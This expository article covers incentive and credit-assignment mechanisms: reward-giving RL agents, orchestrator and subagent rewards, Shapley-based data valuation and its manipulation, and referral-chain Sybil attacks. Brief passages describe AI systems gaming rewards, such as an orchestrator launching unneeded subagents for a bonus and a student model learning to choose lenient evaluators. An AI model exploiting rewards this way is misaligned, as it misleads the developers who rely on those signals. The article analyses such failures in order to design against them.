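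For much of training, the harvester gave its partner more reward for successful cleaning than for attempts that missed the waste. After 40,000 rounds, it was also rewarding misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have forgotten the difference because its partner no longer missed. Giving rewards carried almost no penalty, so there was little pressure to relearn the difference.

"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" uses a low weight on the cost of giving rewards because a higher one can drive the rewards to zero before either agent has learned what they can achieve. It also warns that a weight of zero may lead to lavish rewards with no useful purpose. LIO therefore needs a developer to set this weight carefully, and it requires knowing or estimating how the recipient learns. That is reasonable in a simulation, but a program that hires another company's model may have very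 little information about how that model learns.

### Gifts between learners

A simpler approach is to let ordinary learners give each other rewards. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) tested this with ten agents in a game called Harvest, where apples regrow only near other apples, so greedy picking can leave the field bare. Agents can fire a beam that removes others from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a gifting beam that splits a reward of 1 among the agents in range.

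In one version, the gift came out of the giver's own reward. In the other two, it came from a budget that the giver couldn't spend on anything else. One budget started at 40, and the other grew by 1 for every two apples the agent gathered.

Only the agents whose gifts came out of their own reward avoided a long collapse in the harvest during training. They reached their best performance nearly 2,000 rounds earlier than the others. Agents with separate budgets for gifts had the same collapse as agents that couldn't give at all.

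Lupu and Precup found that much of the benefit was probably a side effect of random actions during training, rather than a result of agents learning to pay each other for restraint. Learners try random actions, so an agent with others in range sometimes gave a gift by accident and lost reward. To avoid this, agents learned early to remove whoever was in front of them. This improved their aim, which later helped them keep the number of harvesters low enough for the apples to regrow.

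Rewarding restraint may have played a smaller part, because agents whose gifts reduced their own reward were slower to become greedy even when Lupu and Precup disabled both beams. But the agents eventually stopped giving deliberately in all three versions. They couldn't tell each other apart, so they couldn't return a favour or stop giving to an agent that never did.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that agents never gain by giving gifts that lower their own payoff in a game they play only once. A gift can't affect what the others do at the same moment, so the giver would always do better to make the same move without the gift.

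Gifts can still affect which outcome learners reach before they stop giving. Wang and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt, where two players earn 2 each if both hunt, and a player that forages always earns 1. A player that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, depending on the version. Each player can also give the other 10. The table shows how often the learners ended up hunting together, out of 1,024 runs of each game.

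| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (lone hunter loses 2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk (loses 6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| High risk (loses 10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, repeated ten times | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Wang and colleagues argue that gifts reduce the risk of hunting. This can't be the full explanation for the games played once, because a player receives the gift whether it hunts or forages. The gift raises the payoffs of both actions equally, and in Wang and colleagues' learning equations it has no effect on the recipient's updates. The benefit in those equations must come from the giver. Giving lowers the giver's payoff so much that hunting and foraging without a gift both look good by comparison. This can strengthen whichever of the two the agent already does more often, so an agent that leans towards hunting may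 keep hunting. In the repeated game, a gift could reward a player for hunting, since players can respond to what happened in the previous round.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) describes a method in which each agent passes on fractions of its reward to other agents. An agent that earns 10 and gives a neighbour 20% keeps 8. These fractions are pass-through shares, set by a developer's formula that estimates the agent's relationship with each of the others. Because the agent doesn't choose the shares to maximise its own return, it has no incentive to give too little.

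### Binding contracts

An agent that gives a reward in advance can't be sure of getting anything for it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell's *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) solves this problem with contracts that the environment enforces. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a rule for moving reward between the agents based on what they do. The rule is binding if the others accept it; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

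In the prisoner's dilemma above, the first player could propose that anyone who defects alone must pay the other player 1.5. A lone defector would then lose 1.5 instead of nothing, so a player whose opponent cooperates does better by cooperating too and losing only 1. A player whose opponent defects also does better by cooperating, because it loses 1.5 instead of 2. Both players therefore cooperate, and their total loss falls from 4 to 2.

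The proposer can keep all of this gain by adding a fee of 1 for itself. The second player then loses 2, the same as it would have lost without a contract, while the proposer loses nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem covers far more complicated games. If the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, in equilibrium they always achieve the highest possible total reward, and the proposer still keeps the whole gain.

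In experiments with two, four and eight agents, learners with contracts generally did better as a group than selfish learners without them. The five games included one-move dilemmas and simulations with shared resources.

The proposer therefore learns to allocate reward efficiently but not generously. It can't leave the other agent with less than it would have earned without a contract, because the other agent can refuse. The worker in the one-sided Escape Room had no such protection. However, a contract can only depend on what its enforcer can observe, so it could penalise a visible defection in a game but not the careless check from the first section.

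### Who rewards a language-model subagent

A language-model orchestrator splits a task, passes the pieces to subagents and combines their results. This resembles a feudal hierarchy, but in most systems the developer, rather than the orchestrator, sets any rewards the subagents receive.

Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5, a model released in January 2026, but kept the subagents' weights fixed, so there was no training reward to allocate among the subagents. The orchestrator's reward depended mainly on the result of the whole task, with a temporary bonus for starting subagents in parallel. The orchestrator could earn that bonus by starting subagents it didn't need, so Moonshot added a second bonus for subtasks that the subagents completed.

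When developers also train the subagents, the simplest approach is to give every agent the same reward for the final answer, which is the opposite of reward hiding. Suppose a subagent finds the right document 90% of the time, but the orchestrator misreads a third of those documents. The final answer is then correct only 60% of the time, and a third of the subagent's good work gets no reward. The developer can instead grade each subtask or split the final reward with a formula such as the Shapley value, but the orchestrator still doesn't set the rewards.

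The agents in Qi and colleagues' market pay each other, but the payments affect only which prompts survive, and the model isn't trained.

A developer could fully delegate reward allocation by letting the orchestrator grade its subagents and then training the subagents on those grades. If the orchestrator gave up nothing by grading, it would have little reason to avoid giving useless work high grades. It would also face the delay that made ordinary learners fail in Escape Room, since an accurate grade helps the orchestrator only after the subagent has learned from it. If the grades used up a budget that the orchestrator would benefit from keeping, it would have a reason to grade good work too low.

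### Models that pay their evaluators

OpenBlock Labs' *Pay-to-Learn* (2025), the company's account of its own demonstration, describes payments in the other direction, from the model being trained to its evaluator. A "student" model learning to write code, for example, reads short descriptions of several evaluator models and picks one. It sends its work and pays $0.001 in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The evaluator returns a critique, a confidence score and a numerical reward for training the student. Payment takes about three seconds. OpenBlock Labs also added the system to Atropos, an open-source training framework from Nous Research, where payments can be real or simulated.

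The demonstration shows that models can make such payments automatically, but OpenBlock Labs reports no measurements of whether the students learned more as a result. It compares the fee with $2 to $5 for human annotation. The fee is several thousand times lower, but it saves money only if the feedback is good enough to replace a person's.

OpenBlock Labs expects competition to improve the evaluators because good ones will attract more students, but this depends on how the students choose. The fee is the same for a careful review and a careless one, and the evaluator sets the reward of the model that pays it. Suppose a strict evaluator gives a faulty program 0.3 and a lenient one gives it 0.9. If these scores are also used to reward the student's choice of evaluator, the student will learn to pick the lenient one, and the strict evaluator will lose its income. The developer could avoid this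 by rewarding the choice based on a separate test of the student's work, with a score that neither the student nor the evaluator can set.

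## Measuring what a supplier contributed

A separate test can show how good the finished work is, but not how to split the credit among several suppliers. One way to split it is to compare what different combinations of suppliers could have achieved. The best-known formula for this is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s.

### The Shapley value

*On Shapley Value in Data Assemblage Under Independent Utility* (Luo, Pei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three data owners. A buyer wants a list of customers and the car companies that interest them. One social network has recorded a customer's interest in the Porsche 911 Targa, and another the same customer's interest in Audi. A data company owns a directory that links both the 911 Targa and Audi to Volkswagen. Combining the directory with either network's record produces the entry the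 buyer wants.

Suppose the buyer pays 60 for the entry, the owners join one at a time, and whoever completes the entry gets the 60. The directory completes the entry in four of the six possible orders, those in which it joins second or third. In the other two, the directory joins first and the next network to join completes the entry, which happens once for each network. Each owner's Shapley value is its average payment over the six orders, which is 40 for the directory and 10 for each network.

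In general, if *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* can achieve and there are *n* suppliers, the Shapley value of supplier *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every group *S* that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*. The first network adds something only when the directory alone comes before it, which happens in 1! × 1!/3!, or one sixth, of the orders.

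The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Balance: the payments add up to the value of the whole group's work.
- Symmetry: two suppliers that add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
- Zero element: a supplier that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: a supplier's payment for two tasks is the sum of its payments for each.

A simpler measure, leave-one-out, is the value lost when one supplier leaves. Both networks score zero because each can replace the other, even though the directory is useless without at least one of them.

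### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the formula to training data and called the result Data Shapley. Here *v*(*S*) is the test score of a model trained only on the data in *S*. A dataset's value therefore depends on the learning algorithm, how the payer scores the model and the other data. Patient records that help predict one disease could be useless for predicting another.

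Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centres in this way. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, which means adding its records made predictions worse on average. They suggest this is because age was the strongest predictor overall, but healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age.

Negative values are awkward for a payer, because limited liability prevents it from charging the supplier. If three centres have values of 60, 50 and −10, their data is worth 100 in total, but paying the first two in full costs 110.

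Exact computation requires a score for every possible group of suppliers, and *n* suppliers form 2ⁿ groups. With 22 centres, there are about 4.2 million groups, and each may need its own trained model. Training one can take from hours to months, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values by sampling. Their program puts the data sources in a random order, adds them one at a time, retrains the model after each addition and credits each source with the change in score. Once the score is close to the full dataset's score, the program stops retraining and credits the remaining sources with nothing. It repeats the process with new orders and averages the results.

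Sampling errors matter most for small suppliers. Luo and colleagues point out that an error of 0.1% of the total payment can exceed a small supplier's true value. With 10,000 suppliers, the average share is 0.01%, a tenth of that error.

### Scoring data during training

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) calculates each training example's value while the model trains. Training consists of many small updates, each using a batch of examples. For each update, the method estimates how the model's error on a test example would have changed if the update had used only part of the batch.

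Because each update is small, the combined effect of the examples is close to the sum of their separate effects, so there is no need to try different orders. A training example's value for one update is roughly the step size times the dot product of its gradient and the test example's gradient. A gradient measures how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the model's error on an example. The dot product is large and positive when learning from the training example also reduces the error on the test example. A supplier's total is the sum of these values over all its examples and the whole training run.

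A more detailed version also accounts for overlap between examples in the same batch. Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested both on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The simple version estimated an update's effect to within about 10% and took about as long as ordinary training. The detailed version was accurate to within about 4% and took twice as long. It gave negative values to about 16% of the texts. With either version, removing the texts with negative values and retraining let the model reach the same test error in about 25% fewer updates.

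These formulas assume plain gradient steps, but developers usually train large models with Adam, which adjusts each step based on earlier gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this can change what an example is worth. Shapley values estimated by retraining with Adam had a correlation of only 0.06 with those estimated by retraining with plain gradient steps. Some of that gap may be noise, since estimates from retraining are unstable. Comparing two sets of Adam runs would show how much.

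Ding and colleagues then derived a formula for Adam. Within a single training run, its scores correlated at over 0.99 with the measured effects of single updates, compared with 0.84 for the older formula. They also report a figure of 0.11 for the older approach, which appears to come from comparing separate runs. A faster approximation of the new formula agreed closely with the full version and let training run at 95% of its normal speed.

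The near-perfect correlation applies to one update at a time. It doesn't show how good the finished model would have been without a particular supplier's data, which is what a payment for contribution should reflect. Removing data and retraining comes closer to testing this. A small text classifier reached 88.8% accuracy when Ding and colleagues removed the lowest-valued 10% of examples, 87.0% when they removed a random 10%, and 85.6% when they removed the highest-valued 10%. The scores are therefore informative, but these tests don't establish that the scores are precise enough to divide a payment among suppliers of a large model.

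### Why a fair division is not yet a truthful one

Even an exact Shapley value gives suppliers no guarantee that honesty pays. The argument goes as follows:

1. The formula starts with a list of suppliers and a value for every group of them.
2. The four axioms connect the payments to that list and those values. None compares what a supplier earns by reporting honestly with what it could earn by misreporting.
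3. In a data market, the list and the values depend on what suppliers submit. A supplier can withhold records, alter them or register under two names.
4. After such a change, the formula still satisfies all four axioms for the new list and values, even if the dishonest supplier now earns more.

The axioms therefore don't make a payment rule truthful.

The axioms also leave out costs. If one of the social networks spent 15 preparing its record, a payment of 10 would leave it with a loss, but paying whatever cost it reports would give it a reason to overstate that cost. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) lists inflating costs, withholding or obscuring data, and doctoring metadata among the ways a data provider can cheat.

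A supplier can also cheat during the valuation. In federated learning, each supplier, or client, contributes to training without handing over its data, so the appraiser must ask the clients to take part in retraining for each group. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that a client can raise its Shapley value by using different data in these retraining runs.

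For example, suppose two clients' data are worth 40 each alone and 100 together, so the Shapley value gives each client 50. If the first client secretly uses better data when the appraiser tests it alone, and scores 60, its Shapley value rises to 60 and the other's falls to 40. The buyer still receives the same model.

### Selling the same data twice

Suppose sellers A and B have identical data, and either copy is enough to earn a payment of 1. Each seller gets 1/2. If A lists a second copy under another name, there are three identical datasets, each earning 1/3, and A collects 2/3. The buyer gains nothing, and A's extra 1/6 comes out of B's payment.

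*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) uses this example to show that the Shapley value is a poor fit for goods that sellers can copy for free. If A lists *k* extra copies, its share is (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*), so four extra copies raise it to 5/6. B has the same incentive, and if listings are free, neither has a reason to stop adding copies. Sellers can also exploit the simple version of the one-run formula by copying, because it ignores overlap and a second copy of a text can score as much as the first.

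A supplier can also earn more by splitting its dataset. If the result needs both A's and B's data, each gets 1/2 of the payment. If A divides its data between two names and all three pieces are essential, each piece gets 1/3 and A again collects 2/3. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses this case to prove that no mechanism can pay exact Shapley values to every listed name and also remove the gain from false names. A fee for each extra name can limit the splitting. In this example, a second name earns A another 1/6 of the payment and a third earns another 1/12, so a fee of 1/10 would make A stop at two names.

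Agarwal and colleagues propose paying less for data that resembles other data on sale. They measure the similarity of each pair of datasets on a scale from 0 to 1 and add up each dataset's similarities to all the others. They then multiply the dataset's Shapley value by e^(−*λs*), where *s* is this sum and *λ* sets the strength of the discount. Setting *λ* to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, is enough to remove the gain from copying. At that level, each exact duplicate of a dataset on the market halves that dataset's payment. The table shows payments as percentages of the revenue, before and after A lists a second copy.

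| Rule | A and B, both honest | A after copying | B after A copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50% each | 67% | 33% |
| Discount with *λ* = 0.69 | 25% each | 17% | 8% |
| Discount with *λ* = 1 | 18% each | 9% | 5% |

Copying now costs A at least a third of its income. But the two honest sellers lose at least half of theirs even if neither copies, because the discount applies to independently collected data just as it does to copies. An intermediary that keeps the undistributed money would also have a reason to exaggerate how similar the datasets are. And a seller could still copy to drive B out of the market. At the weaker discount, A loses about 8 points of income by copying, while B loses about 17.

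Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the revenue and remove the gain from copying. Three identical datasets look the same whether they belong to three sellers or two. A rule that treats them alike and pays out everything must give each a third, so a seller who copied their own dataset gets two thirds instead of half. Agarwal and colleagues' marketplace is "truthful" only in that buyers have a reason to bid what accuracy is worth to them; the term doesn't cover what sellers submit.

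*Towards Replication-Robust Data Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) proposes a remedy for copying based on causal reasoning. The usual method values a group of datasets by retraining a model on that group's data, so a copy earns credit whenever it joins before the original. The proposed method instead trains a single model on all the data. To simulate a dataset's absence, it replaces that dataset's values with random draws from their usual range, ignoring the values in the other datasets. If the model gives a copy no weight of its own, adding the copy never changes a prediction, so the copy earns nothing. The original earns the same as before, the market still pays out all its revenue, and a spiteful seller can't hurt others by copying.

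The proof assumes that the copy has no direct effect on the model's predictions, so it does not contradict Agarwal and colleagues' impossibility result. The assumption is reasonable for a copy with added noise, because a regression with enough data will rely on the cleaner original. If the copy is exact, the data cannot show which is the original. The impossibility result still applies in that case, so the market would have to identify exact duplicates another way, such as by checking who owned the data first.

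Honest sellers can lose under this remedy too. Falconer and colleagues tested it on simulated output from nine wind farms in South Carolina. One farm bought data from others to improve its forecasts. When one of the sellers listed four copies of its data, its income rose under the usual method but stayed the same under the causal one.

Even without copies, though, the causal method moved much of one honest farm's income to another farm with closely related data, because the model relied more directly on the second farm's readings. The first farm's data would still have been useful if the second had left the market. Payments also become unreliable when datasets are highly correlated and there are few observations, because which dataset the model relies on depends partly on chance.

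Burnat and Davidson instead group similar items into clusters and calculate a value for each cluster rather than each seller. On artificial classification tasks, sellers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times under this method. The method can't detect a seller who splits data into pieces with nothing in common, unless the market has other evidence, such as linked accounts. It also needs a second rule for dividing each cluster's payment, and dividing a payment in stages can change what everyone gets.

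### Dividing in stages

If a result needs A, B and C, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. But suppose A first divides the payment with B and C counted as a single party. A gets 1/2, and B and C then split the other half, getting 1/4 each. Every step follows the Shapley formula, and nobody has misreported anything.

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, extends the Shapley value to suppliers that belong to groups. It averages contributions only over the orders in which the members of each group join one after another. With B and C in a group, four of the six orders remain: ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA. The last supplier to join completes the result. A is last in two of the orders and B and C in one each, so their shares are again 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

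If A is the intermediary, it gains by treating its suppliers as a single party. A's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 with two essential suppliers, and from 1/10 to 1/2 with nine. The advantage repeats down a chain. If four essential parties each divide what they receive with everyone below them as a single party, they end up with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

An intermediary that represents suppliers to a payer and takes a cut of what they earn has a different incentive. In the example with three essential parties, B and C together get 2/3 if they are separate and 1/2 as a group, so their representative would list them separately. Suppliers that can replace each other earn more in total as a group. The table shows the Owen values for the buyer's payment of 60 in the car example.

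| Grouping | Directory | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Both networks together | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Directory and first network together | 45 | 15 | 0 |

An intermediary that represents both networks raises their combined income from 20 to 30, because the directory can no longer rely on one network if the other stays out. This is the same loss of competition that made mergers of substitute workers costly for a principal.

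An intermediary that signs up the directory and one network does even better. The pair can produce the entry alone, so the other network adds nothing and gets nothing. Within the pair, the directory gets 45 because it could have worked with the other network instead. If the two split the 60 equally, the directory would get 30 and would be better off outside the group.

A payer could prevent this by fixing the groups itself before anyone knows what the payments will be. But it would need to know which suppliers work together, and an intermediary can hide that by registering them under separate names.

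### When the payer is also the appraiser

The intermediary may be the only party with the data, the model and the test results. If it also keeps whatever it doesn't pay out, it can pay less in several ways while still following the formula.

The intermediary can understate how much the data helped. If accuracy rose by 8 points and the intermediary reports 5, a supplier credited with half the gain receives payment for 2.5 points instead of 4. The intermediary can also exaggerate how well it could have done without the suppliers. In Falconer and colleagues' market, the buyer pays for the improvement over a forecast based on its own data, so a buyer that overstates the quality of that forecast pays less.

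The choice of test set affects how suppliers share the payment. Suppose A's data helps a model answer one extra legal question in five, and B's data does the same for medical questions. On a test with 80 legal and 20 medical questions, A adds 16 correct answers and B adds 4, so A gets 80% of the payment. Reversing the mix reduces A's share to 20%. Both tests might be defensible, and a payer that favours one supplier, perhaps because it owns that supplier, can choose the test that gives it the larger share.

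Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, examine choices that are harder to notice. Semivalues are a family of measures that includes the Shapley value and leave-one-out. To calculate one, the appraiser must decide how to score models trained on very little data, even though nobody would use them. Suppose a model trained on A's data scores 60, one trained on B's scores 20, and one trained on both scores 100. The Shapley values are 70 for A and 30 for B. If the appraiser instead scores each single dataset as zero because it is too small to train on, both values become 50, even though the final model is the same.

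Software can hide such choices. OpenDataVal, a package for valuing data, ignores groups of fewer than five examples by default. Diehl and Wilson show that a dishonest appraiser can easily search through defensible settings for the one that most favours a chosen supplier. Even an honest appraiser has no clear principle for choosing between them. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the training method can also change the payments.

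The payer also decides which datasets to use. In *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026) point out that if several sellers offer equally valuable data, a marketplace can earn the most by using one of them and paying the others nothing. They propose guaranteeing each seller a minimum payment. Finding the most profitable way to do this is computationally hard, but they give an approximate method for data with diminishing returns. They leave open how to get sellers to report their minimums truthfully.

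An outside auditor could catch some of this. With access to the data, code and test set, the auditor could retrain the model on a few randomly chosen groups and compare the scores with those the payer reported. The payer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set before seeing the data, so the auditor could later confirm that the test set hadn't changed. Publishing the test set itself would be risky because, as Burnat and Davidson note, suppliers can select data to exploit it.

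An audit of the calculation can't establish that the payer chose the right test, but the auditor could recalculate the payments under several reasonable settings and report the range. In the example above, A would learn that its share ranges from 50% to 70%. Suppliers might also want to know why they earned less than someone else. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (Si and Pei, 2025) presents a way to explain why one data owner's Shapley value exceeds another's. Such explanations could help a supplier question a result, but they don't show whether the scores behind it were reported honestly.

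If no auditor can check the scores directly, the market could hire independent evaluators and use peer prediction, which pays people based on how their reports relate to other people's. Suppose half of all datasets are good, and two evaluators each test a dataset with a method that is right 80% of the time. If both report honestly, they agree 68% of the time. If one reverses its findings, they agree 32% of the time, so paying for agreement rewards honesty as long as the other evaluator is honest.

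The evaluators could also agree every time by calling every dataset good. To prevent this, the payment can be based on how often their verdicts match on the same dataset minus how often they match on different datasets. Honest evaluators then score 68% − 50% = 18%, while two who always say "good" score 100% − 100% = 0%. This gives evaluators a reason to report what they found, provided they work separately and don't coordinate on something easier to observe, such as file size. But if both use a test set that the payer chose, they can honestly agree on a verdict biased by that choice.

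## Fixed shares passed to those upstream

A payer can fix everyone's share before the work starts, instead of measuring contributions or relying on an intermediary's judgement. Money then passes upstream by formula, from whoever delivers the result to those who made it possible, such as the person who recruited a finder or the people who wrote the code a program relies on. The intermediary can no longer decide to pay them less, but the payments depend on who appears in the chain and how much revenue someone reports, so people may gain by misreporting either.

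### The balloon contest

On 5 December 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, moored ten red weather balloons at undisclosed public sites across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found them in just under nine hours (DARPA, 2009).

The MIT team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. It promised $2,000 to the finder, $1,000 to whoever had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. Suppose Alice recruits Bob, Bob recruits Carol, and Carol recruits Dave, who finds a balloon. Dave gets $2,000, Carol $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250. The remaining $250 goes to charity. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010), the team's own account, gives the general formula. In a chain of *r* people ending with the finder, the person in position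 *k* gets 4,000/2^(*r* − *k* + 1). The total paid to the chain is 4,000(1 − 1/2^*r*), which is always less than $4,000.

If the whole $4,000 had gone to the finder, members would have had reason to keep the contest to themselves, since every recruit would have been a rival. Pickard and colleagues use a five-person example to show how the chain payments change this. Three people know about a balloon, and two of those three each have one friend who doesn't. Everyone who knows is equally likely to find it. If neither tells their friend, each expects a third of $2,000, or $667. If only one tells, that person expects $750 and the other $500. If both tell, each expects $600. Each does better by telling, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither told. In larger networks, recruiting all one's friends is an equilibrium if nobody's direct and indirect recruits make up more than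 half of the population.

The team signed up almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. The longest recruitment chain had 14 levels, but chains tended to die out because each member recruited only 0.93 others on average, even excluding people who joined on their own and recruited nobody. The team reached as many people as it did partly because 845 separate recruitment trees had started.

The contest is weak evidence that the chain payments caused MIT's win. A team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute promised its winnings to the American Red Cross, as Scientific American reported, and found nine balloons in nearly the same time as MIT. According to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, that team had about 1,400 members after three weeks of recruiting. Another team, from several universities' information schools, found six balloons, five of them by searching public information.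 MIT News reports that the charity pledge generated few tweets compared with MIT's offer, but tweets measure publicity rather than sightings.

Madnick (2022) raises a further doubt in *Bursting a Few Balloons Regarding the Famous DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, after talking to people from DARPA and the MIT team. Passers-by often came across a balloon without having heard of the contest. The DARPA attendant gave them a certificate with the coordinates, and they went online, found that MIT was still recruiting and sharing its prize, and joined. The $2,000 finder's fee gave them a reason to choose MIT, but no chain of recruiters had sent them out to look. The chains might still have made the team easier to find. To separate the effect of chain payments from that of the finder's fee, a team would have to offer both to some randomly chosen members and only the fee to others.

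A later contest produced mostly short chains. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (Duhaime, Bond and colleagues, 2019) describes a referral prize at Climate CoLab, an MIT website where people propose ways to deal with climate change. More than 36,000 people clicked on a referral link and 351 joined, but only 42 of those were indirect recruits, referred by someone who had also come through the prize. One of the 42 helped win the $10,000 grand prize in 2014. Three of the five indirect recruits who wrote proposals became finalists, compared with 13 of the 52 direct recruits who wrote proposals, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

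The sharing rule also provided no way to check the reports. MIT received more than 200, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. Some people sent doctored photographs, and one reported a balloon in Florida from an internet address near Los Angeles. The team paid only for real balloons, so these people were presumably trying to mislead it rather than collect a reward. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) found in *Impossible by Conventional Means* that similar contests later suffered from sabotage and impersonation.

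### Recruiting yourself

Dave can raise his pay by signing up again under a false name through his own link and reporting the balloon under that name. The false name gets $2,000 as the finder, and his real name gets $1,000 as the recruiter, for a total of $3,000. A second false name brings his total to $3,500, and with enough names he can take almost all of the $4,000.

Most of this money comes from the people above him. If he uses one false name, Carol's payment falls from $1,000 to $500, Bob's from $500 to $250 and Alice's from $250 to $125. Together they lose $875, and the charity loses the other $125. Carol could do the same by recruiting Dave through a second name, which would earn her $1,500.

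Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack or false-name attack. A data seller can do something similar by listing copies of its data under several names to raise its Shapley value. Pickard and colleagues acknowledge the weakness but found no successful case in their data, perhaps because the contest was too short for people to notice the opportunity.

MIT fixed the shares centrally. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) describes a related scheme, proposed by Cebrian and others in 2012, in which each person instead decides how much of their reward to offer those they recruit. Chen and others proved in 2013 that this scheme can't prevent false-name attacks either.

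### What a resistant rule gives up

*Mechanisms for Multi-Level Marketing* (Emek, Karidi and colleagues, 2011) studies sellers who reward customers for bringing in other customers. Suppose a product costs $20, and each sale earns the buyer's recruiter $5, the recruiter's recruiter $2.50, and so on. A customer with ten direct recruits gets $50. If she first buys a copy under a false name and then buys her own as that name's recruit, the false name earns $5 from her purchase and $25 from her ten recruits, so she receives an extra $30 for spending an extra $20.

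Rules of this kind, in which the reward shrinks by a fixed fraction at each level, are called geometric. Emek and colleagues prove that only geometric rules meet three conditions:

- The rewards from separate branches of recruits add up.
- A person's reward depends only on how many recruits there are at each level below.
- For someone with a single direct recruit, the recruit's reward determines the person's own.

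Emek and colleagues require that a person's reward depend only on the recruits below them. Under that requirement, no rule that resists false names can guarantee people any fixed fraction of what their recruits earn. Such a rule therefore can't include MIT's promise that Carol would get half of what Dave got.

One alternative is to ignore each person's largest branch of recruits. The customer with ten recruits then gets $45. A false name above her has only one branch, the one that contains her, so it earns nothing. But honest people with only one branch, such as Alice, Bob and Carol, also earn nothing. This rule also protects only against people who keep all their recruits under one name. Emek and colleagues found another rule that resists every kind of split, but they admit it is hard to explain and leaves many recruits uncounted.

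Another approach is to drop that requirement and pay less as the chain gets longer, counting the people above as well as those below. Recruiters can then still get a fixed fraction of what their recruits get. *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (Tang and Zhang, 2023) shows how quickly the finder's payment must fall. If each recruiter gets half of what their recruit gets, every extra name must reduce the finder's payment by at least a third. With a budget of $4,000, the finder could get $4,000 alone, $2,667 in a chain of two, $1,778 in a chain of three and $1,185 in a chain of four. The table shows how this would affect Dave.

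| What Dave does | MIT's rule | Payment that falls with length |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly as the fourth in the chain | $2,000 | $1,185 |
| Adds one false name | $3,000 | $1,185 |
| Joins directly and ignores Carol's link | $2,000 | $4,000 |

People no longer gain by using false names, but Dave now gains by bypassing the people who recruited him. Under MIT's rule he had no reason to do this, because a finder's payment didn't depend on the length of the chain. Tang and Zhang's model avoids the problem by assuming that people can be reached only through their recruiters, which was not true of a contest with a public website.

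The falling payment also encourages real people to pose as one. Bob, Carol and Dave would get $2,074 in total if they reported honestly, but $2,667 if they presented themselves as a single finder recruited by Alice. Tang and Zhang prove that no rule can prevent both kinds of cheating and still pay everyone in a chain of three or more. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose one name earns *X*. Two names in its place would earn *P* and *Q*, and three would earn *A*, *B* and *C*.
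2. If false names never pay, *X* is at least *P* + *Q*. For the same reason, *P* is at least *A* + *B*, and *Q* is at least *B* + *C*. So *X* is at least *A* + 2*B* + *C*.
3. If three people never gain by posing as one, *X* is at most *A* + *B* + *C*.
4. Both can be true only if *B* is zero, so the person in the middle gets nothing.

Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons*, accept a weaker guarantee. In Bitcoin, computers (nodes) compete to authorise transactions for a fee. A node that passes on a transaction creates more rivals for the fee, so it has an incentive to keep the transaction to itself. Babaioff and colleagues propose paying every node in the chain leading to the one that authorises the transaction, up to a maximum length.

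Suppose the fee is 1, the chain can have at most five places and each node that passed the transaction on gets 1. The node that authorises it gets the fee, plus 1 for its own place and 1 for each unused place. A node in third place gets 4. If it adds a false name, it gets 3 for fourth place and 1 for third, which is still 4. A node could also add a false name before passing the transaction on, and would then earn 2 instead of 1 if a node below it authorised the transaction. But the false name uses up a place, so the transaction reaches one level fewer. If every node has three others to pass it to, this removes about two thirds of the nodes that could earn it anything.

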